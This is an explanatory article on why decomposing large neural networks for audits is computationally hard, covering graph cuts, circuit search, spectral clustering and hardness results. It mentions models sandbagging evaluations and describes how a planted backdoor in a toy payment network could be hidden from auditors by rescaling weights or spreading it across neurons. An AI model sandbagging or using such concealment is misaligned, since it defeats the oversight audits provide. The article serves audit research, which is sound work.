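# Computational limits on decomposing frontier-scale AI models for audit

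## What does an auditor want from taking a model apart, and what can make it hard?

Decomposing an AI model means describing a trained neural network as parts and connections that are easier to inspect than the full list of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Auditors examine models to find harmful or hidden behaviour, or evidence that it is absent. Decomposition appeals to them because external tests can miss things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, mentions sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. The model's answers then reveal little about what it can do, but its internals may still reveal the sandbagging.

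An auditor with full access can read every weight, but making sense of the weights is hard. Some of the difficulty is computational, because answering certain questions about a network seems to take more steps than any computer could carry out. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and several groups have applied it to interpreting networks.

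### What is inside a network

The simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute a layer, the network multiplies the activations of the layer before by the weights, adds a constant to each sum (the bias) and applies a simple function. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, write this as

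h_i = f_i(h_(i−1) W_i + b_i),

where h_0 is the input, W_i the table of weights into layer i and b_i the biases. Inside the network they take f to be the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If one draws the neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as edge strengths, the result is the weight graph.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, alternates perceptron blocks with attention heads. A head moves information between positions in the text, and the amount it moves from each position depends on the text. Part of a transformer's effective wiring therefore changes from one input to the next, and a fixed graph of the weights cannot show that part. Much of the theory nevertheless covers only perceptrons. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) defend that choice in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner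 Interpretability*, partly by arguing that perceptrons are a key component of transformers.

A toy network that approves payments can illustrate what auditors try to do. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. Neuron A computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), so it is 1 only if x1 (the card is valid) and x2 (the account has funds) are both 1. Neuron B computes ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1), where x3 and x4 represent the two halves of a secret code that somebody planted. The output is 1, "approve", if A + B − 1 is at least zero, so the network approves a payment if the card is valid and the account has funds, or if the full code is present.

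### Three ways to take it apart

Partition puts every neuron into a module, a set of neurons with strong connections among themselves and weak ones to the rest. The payment network has seven neurons, counting the inputs, and six edges of strength 1. It splits well into {x1, x2, A, output} and {x3, x4, B}, with one edge between them. The auditor learns that the network has two parts, but not yet what either is for.

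In extraction, an auditor starts from a behaviour and looks for the circuit that produces it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the usual formulation, which is to fix a task and a performance measure, then search for a minimal subgraph of the model's computation. For example, when an ordinary payment with inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) is approved, the auditor can switch off x3, x4 and B and the output stays at 1. If the auditor then also switches off x1, x2 or A, the output drops to 0. So x1, x2, A and the output neuron form a sufficient circuit for this approval, and none of them is superfluous.

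Rewriting describes the model in new parts because the original ones are often poor units of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues collect evidence that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers seem too coarse. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that stand for something recognisable. A feature may involve many neurons, each of which may also take part in many other features.

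The leading explanation for this tangle is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. For example, two neurons whose activations may be negative can store three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Reading a feature means multiplying the activations by its direction, adding the products, and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so there is no error. If the first two are present together, both read 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are present, the activations cancel to zero. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

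Sparse dictionary learning, the most popular method of rewriting, aims to undo this. It trains a second, wider network to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Other methods rewrite the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces one that splits a network's whole list of parameters into a sum of components, each meant to capture one mechanism.

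In practice people mix the tasks. A circuit can consist of neurons, attention heads or features from a dictionary, and if it uses dictionary features, an error in the rewriting carries over into the extraction. Sharkey and colleagues count decomposition as only the first step of reverse engineering, whichever task the auditor begins with. Someone must then work out what each part does and test whether that description is right.

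### Finding a problem and ruling one out

An auditor looking for a problem needs to find only one clear example. Suppose the auditor of the payment network sees the module {x3, x4, B} and, to find out what it does, sets x3 and x4 to 1. The network approves a payment with no valid card and no funds. The quality of the decomposition then hardly matters, because anyone can run the same input and see the same result. Sharkey and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this use, at least as a way of raising suspicions. They expect that even shallow, correlational descriptions could flag worrying behaviour, and that decomposing the whole network may be unnecessary.

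To rule a problem out, an auditor must show that it occurs on no input, and a decomposition can mislead them about this. The circuit for ordinary approvals agrees with the full network on 13 of the 16 possible inputs, but the three exceptions are the three fraudulent approvals. An auditor who tested the circuit only on ordinary payments would have found no exceptions.

Adolfi and colleagues use the term "coverage" for the range of inputs on which a circuit matches the model. A local circuit matches it on a finite set of known inputs, and a global circuit matches it on all possible inputs. A local claim is often enough to find a problem, but an auditor who says that a behaviour never occurs needs a global claim or must state which inputs the assurance covers. The payment network has only 16 possible inputs, so an auditor can try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens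 (words or pieces of words) has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so any assurance about all of them has to come from reasoning about the model's structure.

There are also intermediate aims. Sharkey and colleagues note that watching for a single kind of behaviour might require understanding the model only on a narrow range of tasks, while formal verification might require understanding it on all tasks. They mention "enumerative safety" too, which would require enumerating or understanding larger circuits or the entire model.

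### What "hard" means

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n or n^3. Theorists call a problem tractable if such a method exists for it. The number of candidate circuits in a network grows exponentially instead, because each subset of neurons is a candidate and n neurons have 2^n subsets. A network with 300 neurons already has about 10^90 candidates.

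NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished grid takes seconds. The question "Does some circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduce the model's output on this input?" is also in NP, because one can check a proposed circuit by counting its neurons, running it once and comparing its output with the model's.

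A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody yet knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists believe none exists, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in this at 96%.

Checking becomes harder when the question concerns all inputs. Suppose an auditor asks whether some circuit of at most 50 neurons agrees with the model on every input. Running a proposed circuit once tests only one input, and there are 2^n possible inputs of n bits. The auditor's question has the form "there exists a circuit such that, for all inputs, the two agree", and questions of this form make up the class Sigma-2. Barceló and colleagues describe this class as what NP could solve with an oracle that answered any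 NP question in a single step. Theorists strongly believe that it contains problems outside NP.

Barceló and colleagues also prove two results that show the gap. Deciding whether changing at most k input values can alter a multilayer perceptron's output is NP-complete, meaning both in NP and NP-hard. For the ordinary payment, setting x1 to 0 is enough to change the output. Deciding whether at most k of the input values guarantee the output, whatever the remaining values are, is complete for Sigma-2, the "exists, for all" class, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. For the ordinary payment, two values are enough, since x1 = x2 = 1 guarantees approval.

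The two audit aims differ in a similar way. An input that triggers the behaviour is itself a short proof that such an input exists, but nobody knows a short proof that works in general for showing that no input triggers it. A search may also find a trigger early by luck, while a search that finds none proves little unless it covered every input.

Sometimes a problem is hard only when one quantity is large, and that quantity stays small in practice. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k if some method solves it in f(k) · n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and f may grow arbitrarily fast. Suppose k is the size of the circuit, k = 10 and n is a billion. A method that takes 2^k · n steps needs about 10^12 of them, while trying every set of k neurons takes roughly n^k, or 10^90 (somewhat fewer if we ignore order). But a fixed-parameter tractable problem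 can still be slow to solve, even for small k. The method in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) solves a problem about logical formulas in time that is linear in the length of the formula and doubly exponential in k. If we ignore constants, the factor 2^(2^k) is 256 for k = 3 and about 4 billion for k = 5.

Theorists expect W[1]-hard problems to have no fixed-parameter method for the chosen quantity. The standard example is finding k nodes in a graph that all connect to one another, where k is the chosen quantity. If circuit search is W[1]-hard for a quantity such as network depth, then keeping networks shallow will not be enough to make the search practical for an auditor.

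This expectation also rests on a conjecture, and one argument for it failed in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables for some constant c above zero. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that finding k mutually connected nodes takes time that grows roughly like n^k. That argument no longer holds, but the conjecture behind W[1]-hardness was weaker and remains open, and Siam still uses W[1]-hardness as a mark of intractability. The refutation has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses,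 and no computer could store an input that large.

If the best answer is too hard to find, a near-best one may be good enough. A method's approximation factor is the largest ratio between the value it returns and the best possible value. If the smallest circuit has 100 neurons, a method with factor 2 never returns one with more than 200. For some problems, even a near-best answer is hard to find. An example is finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph in which no node has more than three edges. A polynomial-time method for this problem with a factor below 145/144 would prove that P equals NP, according to Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026).

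All these labels normally describe the worst case. No fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but most of the instances people meet in practice may still be easy. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the ground that so little is known about which instances will come up in interpretability. Worst-case analysis is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't settle whether trained networks are among the hard instances.

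### Why polynomial time is not enough

A polynomial-time method, which theorists usually count as tractable, can still be too slow for a model with 10^12 weights. Reading each weight once takes about 10^12 steps, while comparing each weight with every other takes about 10^24. The table converts such step counts into running times at three speeds: 10^9 steps a second, plausible for one processor core following edges through a graph; 10^15, roughly the peak arithmetic rate of one modern AI chip; and 10^19, the rate for ten thousand such chips if the work divides perfectly.

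| Growth | Steps | At 10^9 per second | At 10^15 per second | At 10^19 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10^12 | 17 minutes | 1 millisecond | under a microsecond |
| n^1.5 | 10^18 | 32 years | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| n^2 | 10^24 | 32 million years | 32 years | 28 hours |
| n^3 | 10^36 | 3 × 10^19 years | 3 × 10^13 years | 3 billion years |

A frontier developer could therefore afford a quadratic method, but most outside auditors could not. Memory may run out first, since a table with one byte for every pair of weights would take up a trillion terabytes.

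Even ordinary procedures can take a number of steps that is quadratic in the size of the model. One way to learn what a component contributes is patching, which means replacing its activation with zero or some other value, running the model again and seeing what changes. One run on a single token uses each weight of a dense model about once, so a model with 10^12 weights takes around 10^12 steps. Testing every weight separately takes 10^12 runs, hence 10^24 steps. The choice of which parts to test can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. If the auditor tests neurons instead, and the model has ten million of them, the total falls to 10^19 steps, or about three hours on one chip. That total covers one token and tests one neuron at a time, and testing all pairs of neurons raises it to about 5 × 10^25 steps.

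### Four different obstacles

When a decomposition fails an auditor, it helps to know which of four things went wrong, because the remedies differ.

The best way to take a model apart may be hard to compute. Theorists have proved that it is hard to find the best cut of a graph, for various kinds of cut, and to find the smallest circuit. A rule of thumb may still find a good cut or a small circuit, but the auditor can't be sure that no better one exists.

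A method can also run in polynomial time but still take too much compute to use on a frontier-scale model. A larger budget helps, as do sampling, dividing the model into coarser parts, and estimating the effects of patching with less compute. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the estimates in common use are only first-order approximations, and that it is unclear whether they are good enough.

A model may also lack a structure that can be cleanly separated. If every neuron in the payment network were connected with equal strength to every neuron in the next layer, there would be no clean way to divide it, and even a perfect algorithm could only return the least bad division. Faster computers would not help, though training networks to be easier to decompose might. How often real models are like this is an open question. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes decomposing networks into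 individual mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether researchers should look for a single correct decomposition.

Finally, a guarantee can be true without covering what the auditor needs to know. A proof that a partition comes within a factor of two of the best cut concerns edge strengths and doesn't show what any module does. Fidelity scores for circuits have a similar weakness. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* notes that the circuit a search returns can depend heavily on the chosen measure and threshold. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which circuits closely matched a model's average performance on a task but poorly matched its performance on individual examples. A good average therefore gives almost no evidence to an auditor worried about one prompt in a million.

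## How hard is it to cut a network's weight graph into modules?

To cut a weight graph into modules, an auditor first has to decide how to score a cut. The obvious score is the total weight of the edges between the two parts, and Karger (2000) showed how to find the cut with the lowest total in near-linear time. That cut is usually worthless, because in a large network it tends to separate one weakly connected neuron from everything else. Useful scores therefore also favor parts of similar size, which makes the best cut hard to find.

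### Four ways to score a cut

The notation follows *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which looks for modules in small image classifiers. A_ij is the edge strength between neurons i and j. A neuron's degree d_i is the sum of its edge strengths, the volume vol(S) of a set of neurons S is the sum of their degrees, and W(S, T) is the total strength of the edges between S and T. S̄ is the set of neurons outside S. The graph has n neurons and total edge strength m, so its volume is 2m.

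Balanced bisection minimises W(S, S̄) over all sets S with exactly n/2 neurons. Modules need not be equal in size, so theorists also study balanced separators, where each side must hold at least a fixed share of the neurons, such as a third.

Sparsest cut puts the balance into the score itself and minimises

W(S, S̄) / (|S| · |S̄|).

The denominator is the number of neuron pairs that the cut separates, which is largest when the two sides are the same size. Every pair counts equally in this uniform version. In the non-uniform version, the user assigns each pair a demand, and the denominator is the total demand of the separated pairs.

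Normalised cut measures size by volume. For modules X_1 to X_k it is

n-cut = W(X_1, X̄_1)/vol(X_1) + … + W(X_k, X̄_k)/vol(X_k),

so each term is the share of a module's edge weight that leaves the module. Conductance is similar, but applies to a single cut and divides by the smaller of the two volumes. With two modules, the n-cut lies between the conductance and twice the conductance.

Modularity, which one maximises, compares the weight inside the modules with what chance would put there:

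Q = Σ_i [ W_in(X_i)/m − (vol(X_i)/2m)² ],

where W_in(X_i) is the weight of the edges inside module i. The squared term is roughly the share of weight that would fall inside the module if someone rewired the edges at random and kept every neuron's degree.

Two triangles joined by one edge make a small test case. The graph has six nodes and seven edges of strength 1, and each triangle has volume 7. Cutting the bridge between them gives these scores:

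| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | one edge crosses | 1 |
| Sparsest cut | 1/(3 · 3) | 0.11 |
| Conductance | 1/7 | 0.14 |
| n-cut | 1/7 + 1/7 | 0.29 |
| Modularity | 2 · (3/7 − 1/4) | 0.36 |

Here the bridge is the best cut by every score. On large graphs the scores can disagree, and finding the optimum is NP-hard for each of them. Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer proved this for bisection in 1976, Matula and Shahrokhi for uniform sparsest cut in 1990, and Brandes and colleagues for modularity in 2008. Shi and Malik (2000) published Papadimitriou's proof for normalised cut.

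Cygan and colleagues showed in 2014 that bisection is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of edges cut. But their algorithm's running time is exponential in the cube of that number, and any bisection of a dense network cuts billions of edges.

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best modularity (Dinh, Li and Thai, 2015). Maximising modularity can also merge distinct modules in a graph with m edges if each module has fewer than about √(2m) internal edges (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007). For a graph with 10^12 edges of equal strength, that limit is 1.4 million edges, about as many as there are between two groups of 1,200 neurons fully connected to each other. A planted mechanism could easily be smaller than this, and so could be merged with another module.

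### Near-best cuts with a guarantee

Finding the best cut is intractable in general, so theorists look for methods with a small approximation factor. Leighton and Rao (1988) found the first good method for uniform sparsest cut. Its approximation factor is O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log n.

Leighton and Rao's method sends the same amount of flow, f, between every pair of neurons at the same time, with each edge's strength as its capacity. A cut that separates |S| · |S̄| pairs has to carry f · |S| · |S̄|, so f can't exceed the score of the sparsest cut. In the two triangles, nine pairs share the bridge, so the largest f is 1/9, which equals that score. Linear programming finds the largest possible f in polynomial time. Leighton and Rao proved that the sparsest cut's score is at most O(log n) times this f, and showed how to find a cut within that bound. This gap can occur on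 sparse random graphs, where flow between typical pairs has to cross about log n edges, so the edges reach capacity at a low f even though the graph has no sparse cut.

Arora, Rao and Vazirani (2004) improved the factor to O(√log n). Their algorithm places each neuron at a point in a high-dimensional space so that strongly connected neurons lie close together, while the average squared distance over all pairs stays fixed. A real cut would place all the neurons at just two points, one for each side. Squared distances would then satisfy the triangle inequality, so the algorithm imposes that inequality on every three neurons. The result is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time, and a rounding step turns its solution into a cut.

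The integrality gap is the ratio between the true optimum and the program's value, and it limits the approximation factor that one can prove with this program. *Integrality Gaps for Sparsest Cut and Minimum Linear Arrangement Problems*, by Devanur, Khot and colleagues, gives graphs on which the gap grows like log log n, disproving Arora, Rao and Vazirani's conjecture that it stays below a constant. For the non-uniform problem, *Optimal Rounding for Sparsest Cut*, by Chang, Naor and Ren, proves that the gap is √log n, up to constants, so a better factor there would need a different method.

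A model with 10^12 weights might have ten million neurons. For n = 10^7, log₂ n is about 23 and its square root is about 4.8. The theorems multiply these numbers by an unspecified constant. If the overall factor were 5 and the best cut had conductance 0.05, the method could return a cut with conductance 0.25. A quarter of the smaller side's weight would then cross the cut, which is too much for an auditor to consider that side a module.

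Both methods are also too slow in their original form. With ten million neurons, the semidefinite program has about 5 × 10^20 triangle inequalities. Sherman (2009) showed how to get a factor of O(√log n) by solving a modest number of ordinary flow problems instead, and Chen and colleagues (2022) brought the time for each of those close to linear in the number of edges. Together, these results give strong guarantees in not much more than linear time in theory, but the constants are large and the algorithms remain mostly theoretical.

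### Spectral clustering and Cheeger's inequality

Spectral clustering is much simpler. Let D be the table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised Laplacian is D⁻¹(D − A), and its smallest eigenvalue is always 0. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the lowest value of

Σ A_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ d_i x_i²

The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalized Laplacian, λ₂, is the smallest value of the ratio Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ d_i x_i² over all ways of giving each neuron i a number x_i. The upper sum runs over edges, w_ij is the weight of an edge, and d_i is a neuron's degree, the total weight of its edges. The numbers must average to zero when weighted by degree, and they cannot all be zero. If they could take only two values, one for each side of a cut, the ratio would equal the n-cut of that cut. Allowing any numbers can only lower the minimum, so λ₂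 is at most the lowest two-way n-cut, which is at most twice the lowest conductance φ.

Cheeger's inequality adds a bound in the other direction:

λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ₂).

Cheeger proved the original version for curved surfaces in 1970, and Alon and Milman, among others, adapted it to graphs in the 1980s. For the two triangles, the best numbers are proportional to 1, 1, 0.59 on one side and −0.59, −1, −1 on the other, which gives λ₂ ≈ 0.205. The inequality places the best conductance between 0.10 and 0.64, and the true value is 0.14.

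The proof of the upper bound also gives a method for finding a cut. The method sorts the neurons by their numbers, tries a cut at every place in the list and keeps the best one. In the example, the five possible cuts have conductances 1, 0.5, 0.14, 0.5 and 1, so the method finds the bridge. In general, the cut it finds has conductance at most √(2λ₂), and hence at most 2√φ. This bound doesn't get worse as the network grows, but it is loose when good modules exist. If the best conductance is 0.01, the method is only guaranteed to find a cut with conductance at most 0.2.

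To get more than two modules, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses them as k coordinates for each neuron, and groups the points with k-means, a standard clustering heuristic. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2012) proved a version of Cheeger's inequality for k parts, but their guarantee applies to a more careful grouping method than plain k-means.

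Spectral clustering needs little enough computation to run on a frontier model. It mainly multiplies a list of numbers by A, which is equivalent to running the network forwards and backwards with the absolute values of its weights and no ReLUs. For 10^12 weights, each multiplication takes about 2 × 10^12 steps. Repeating it 400 times takes just under 10^15 steps, which one AI chip could do in about a second at its peak rate. In practice, moving the weights through memory would take longer than the arithmetic.

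Stopping the computation of λ₂ too early can lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that no good cut exists. Any trial assignment of numbers gives a value at or above λ₂, so an unfinished computation overestimates λ₂ and makes the network look harder to divide than it is. With a random starting point and enough repetitions, the chance of a serious error becomes very small.

### Splitting everything at once

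An auditor who doesn't know how many modules to expect can use expander decomposition, which fixes a threshold φ and splits the graph until no piece has an internal cut with conductance below φ. Spielman and Teng introduced a near-linear-time version in 2004, with a weaker guarantee about the pieces. Saranurak and Wang (2019) gave an algorithm for graphs with m edges of equal weight. It produces pieces that all meet the threshold, takes O(m log⁴ m / φ) steps, and leaves at most O(φ m log³ m) edges between pieces.

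At frontier scale, the logarithmic factors make this guarantee too weak to give an auditor useful assurance. For m = 10^12, log³ m is about 63,000 in base 2. If the hidden constants are 1, guaranteeing that at most a tenth of the edges run between pieces requires φ below about 1.6 × 10^-6. A piece that meets such a low threshold may still consist of two almost unconnected halves. The bound on the number of steps is then about 1.6 × 10^24, more than it takes to compare every weight with every other. These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithm may do much better on a real network.

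Most programs used on graphs with billions of edges have no approximation guarantee. The Louvain method puts each node in its own module, moves nodes one at a time between modules when this raises modularity, then merges each module into a single node and repeats. Blondel and colleagues (2008) ran it on a web graph with 118 million nodes and over a billion links in about two and a half hours. Multilevel partitioners also merge neighbouring nodes until the graph is small, then cut the small graph and undo the merges while improving the boundary. Meyerhenke, Sanders and Schulz (2017) used a parallel program of this kind to partition a web graph with 3.3 billion edges in under 16 seconds on 512 processor cores. Slota and colleagues (2017) scaled a simpler method to a trillion edges on a supercomputer.

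Size alone does not prevent a weight graph from being partitioned, but weight graphs are much denser than web graphs. A web page has perhaps a few dozen links, while the average neuron in a model with 10^12 weights and ten million neurons has 200,000 edges.

### What the Unique Games proof changed

For non-uniform sparsest cut, whether a fast method could achieve a constant approximation factor, say 2, on networks of every size used to depend on the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains it roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

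*Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives the formal definition. An instance is a graph in which every node needs a label from 1 to R. Each edge has a one-to-one rule, so the label at one end determines the only acceptable label at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many edges as possible. For example, if there are three labels and each step around a square must raise the label by one, with 3 wrapping back to 1, four steps end one label past the start instead of returning to it. At most three of the four edges can therefore be satisfied.

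If some labelling satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each label at one node and following the constraints outwards. The conjecture concerned instances where almost every constraint can be satisfied. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an unreleased model, as part of the collection announced in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results in theoretical computer science, the theorem covers every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2. It gives a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT into Unique Games such that at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints can be satisfied if the formula is satisfiable, and at most a share δ otherwise. Telling these two cases apart is therefore NP-hard.

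The proof has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the written proof almost impossible to read without help from an AI. Other researchers already build on the result. *Almost Tight Hardness of Approximation for 0-Extension* (2026), about a related problem of dividing a graph among fixed terminals, cites the theorem.

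Khot and Vishnoi proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, non-uniform sparsest cut is hard to approximate within any constant factor. Their proof replaces each node of a Unique Games instance with a cloud of 2^R nodes, one for every string of R bits. Choosing label i for a node corresponds to splitting its cloud into the strings with 0 in position i and the strings with 1 there. Edges between clouds encode the instance's rules, so a labelling that satisfies nearly all of them gives a cut that crosses little edge weight. If no labelling does well, every cut that divides the clouds evenly crosses a lot of edge weight.

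Now that the conjecture is proved, this hardness depends only on P and NP being different. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that none of the released results brings us closer to knowing whether they are. Aaronson explains that for a whole range of optimisation problems, not only cuts, it is now NP-hard to do even slightly better than the approximation from semidefinite programming.

An auditor's problem is usually uniform sparsest cut or normalised cut, a related problem that measures parts by volume. Khot and Vishnoi's hard instances rely on demands that specify which pairs of nodes to separate. An auditor would face this non-uniform version only with a list of such pairs, for instance to separate neurons that respond to weapons chemistry from neurons that respond to ordinary chemistry.

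Much less was known about the uniform problem. Guruswami, Sinop and Zhou (2012) observed that nobody had a constant-factor algorithm for balanced separator or uniform sparsest cut, and that nobody had proved it NP-hard to approximate them even within a factor very close to 1. They showed that the most powerful semidefinite programs in the literature still leave a gap between the relaxation's value and the true optimum, but this limits only that family of methods.

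Stronger hardness results for the uniform problem have relied on the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis of Raghavendra and Steurer (2010). Under this hypothesis, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a graph with a small, well-separated set of nodes from a graph where every set of that size has nearly all its edges leaving it. Even detecting that a small module exists would then be hard in the worst case. The hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but nobody has shown the reverse, so the October proof does not establish the hypothesis.

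The hardness result in *Flows in High Degree Places* (November 2026) is still conditional on the hypothesis. The paper studies how to route a graph's edges along a tree without overloading any branch. In its construction, one kind of graph with n nodes allows a load of order εn, while the other kind forces order √ε·n edges across any balanced cut. The ratio between these, 1/√ε, grows without limit as ε shrinks, which rules out fast approximation within any constant factor. The same square root separates the two sides of Cheeger's inequality, so under the hypothesis spectral clustering is close to the best that a fast method can guarantee when the best conductance is a small constant.

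OpenAI's release also includes a family of manuscripts listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* as "Uniform sparsest cut: hardness and semidefinite gaps". If a theorem there ruled out approximation within any constant factor assuming only that P and NP differ, the uniform problem would no longer need the hypothesis. The manuscripts are at different stages of checking, and according to the repository's notes, results without a formal proof could have issues. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Until the uniform result has a formal proof or other researchers have confirmed it, an auditor should treat constant-factor hardness for ordinary partitions as likely but conditional.

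This matters little in practice either way. Hardness for every constant factor concerns graphs that grow without limit, and for ten million neurons √log n is below 5.

### Why random-like weights leave nothing to find

A more basic obstacle is that the network may have no good cut at all. Consider two layers of n neurons with a weight of equal size between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Let S contain a share p of the first layer and a share q of the second, with p + q at most 1 so that S is the smaller side. Its conductance is

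[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] / (p + q) = 1 − 2pq/(p + q).

Because pq is at most (p + q)²/4, the conductance is at least 1/2. The best cut takes half of each layer, and half of each side's weight still crosses it.

When a layer's weights are random, no cut is much better than the average one. If two connected layers have 10,000 neurons each, a cut that halves both crosses 50 million weights, and the sum of so many independent numbers varies little from cut to cut. There are about 2^20000 such cuts, but if the weights follow a normal distribution, even the lowest total is less than 2% below the average. The eigenvalue λ₂ leads to the same conclusion. By standard results on random matrices, λ₂ is about 1 − 1.5/√n for layers of n neurons, or 0.985 here, so Cheeger's inequality puts every cut's conductance at 0.49 or more. An auditor can also compute λ₂ for a real layer, and a value near 1 is good evidence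 that the layer has no clean division.

Measurements on small networks agree. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* divided 200 randomly initialised networks into four modules each and found that every n-cut fell between 2.3 and 2.45, which means the average module sent 58 to 61% of its edge weight to other modules. Whether training lowers that share has to be measured.

Sparse random graphs are easier to cut than dense ones. λ₂ is about 0.80 in a random graph where every node has 100 edges and about 0.06 where every node has three, so Cheeger's lower bound falls from 0.40 to 0.03. Deleting most of a network's weights can therefore produce better-looking cuts by chance alone. In the same paper, networks with 90% of their weights removed had average n-cuts of about 2.0 after the weights were shuffled within each layer.

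Depth can also produce low scores that mean little. In a perceptron with 100 equal layers and uniform weights between neighbouring layers, cutting between layers 50 and 51 severs one of the 99 weight matrices and gives a conductance of 1/99. That score looks excellent, but the auditor learns only that early layers come before late ones.

For transformers, the result depends on how one draws the graph. All blocks read from and add to a shared list of activations, the residual stream. If each entry of that list is a single node, every perceptron neuron in the model connects to the same few thousand nodes, and with uniform weights the limit of 1/2 applies again. If each layer gets its own copy of the list, low-weight cuts by depth are possible again.

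Small modules are hard to see in dense networks even when their internal weights are large. Suppose someone plants a mechanism that uses 50 neurons in each of two layers of 10,000, with weights of 10 among them and 1 everywhere else. Each of these neurons has a total weight of 500 inside the group and 9,950 outside it, so the group's conductance is 0.95. The inner weights would have to be 199 times as large as the others to bring it down to 0.5. Partitioning by conductance would therefore not favor keeping the group together. A search for unusually heavy blocks of weights might well find it, but whoever planted the mechanism could avoid large weights altogether.

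### What a partition guarantee covers

These guarantees all concern the quality of a cut and don't constrain what the parts compute. The lower bound in Cheeger's inequality can show that no good cut exists, in which case an auditor can stop looking for modules.

The weight graph leaves out information that determines behaviour. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out that its graph contains all the weights but none of the biases. In the payment network from the previous section, neuron B responds only to the full secret code because its bias is −1. If the bias were 0, half the code would be enough to get a payment approved, but the weight graph and every possible partition of it would be the same.

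The graph can also change while the behaviour stays the same. ReLU(x/100) · 100 equals ReLU(x) for every x, so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. The payment network originally has a cut with conductance 1/5, which separates {x3, x4, B} from the rest. After A and B are rescaled this way, the network still approves the same payments on all 16 inputs, but the two edges into the output have strength 100, all the others have strength 0.01, and no cut has a conductance below 0.99.

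An auditor can undo this trick by scaling every neuron's incoming weights to a standard size before building the graph. But the auditor has to choose that standard, and different choices can give different modules for the same function. Someone who wanted to hide a module could also spread its work over many neurons with ordinary weights. Even a perfect partitioning algorithm would then return the best cut of the graph without revealing the hidden module.

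## Do trained networks have modules that graph cuts can find?

Most direct evidence on this question comes from small image classifiers. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, extended the experiments of *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* to more kinds of network. They found that training often makes a network easier to cut than expected by chance, though usually not by much.

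### The clusterability experiments

For perceptrons, the researchers used the weight graph from the previous section. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the output of one filter), and the edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting them. They used spectral clustering to divide each network into 12 clusters, then computed the normalised cut. Dividing that score by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster.

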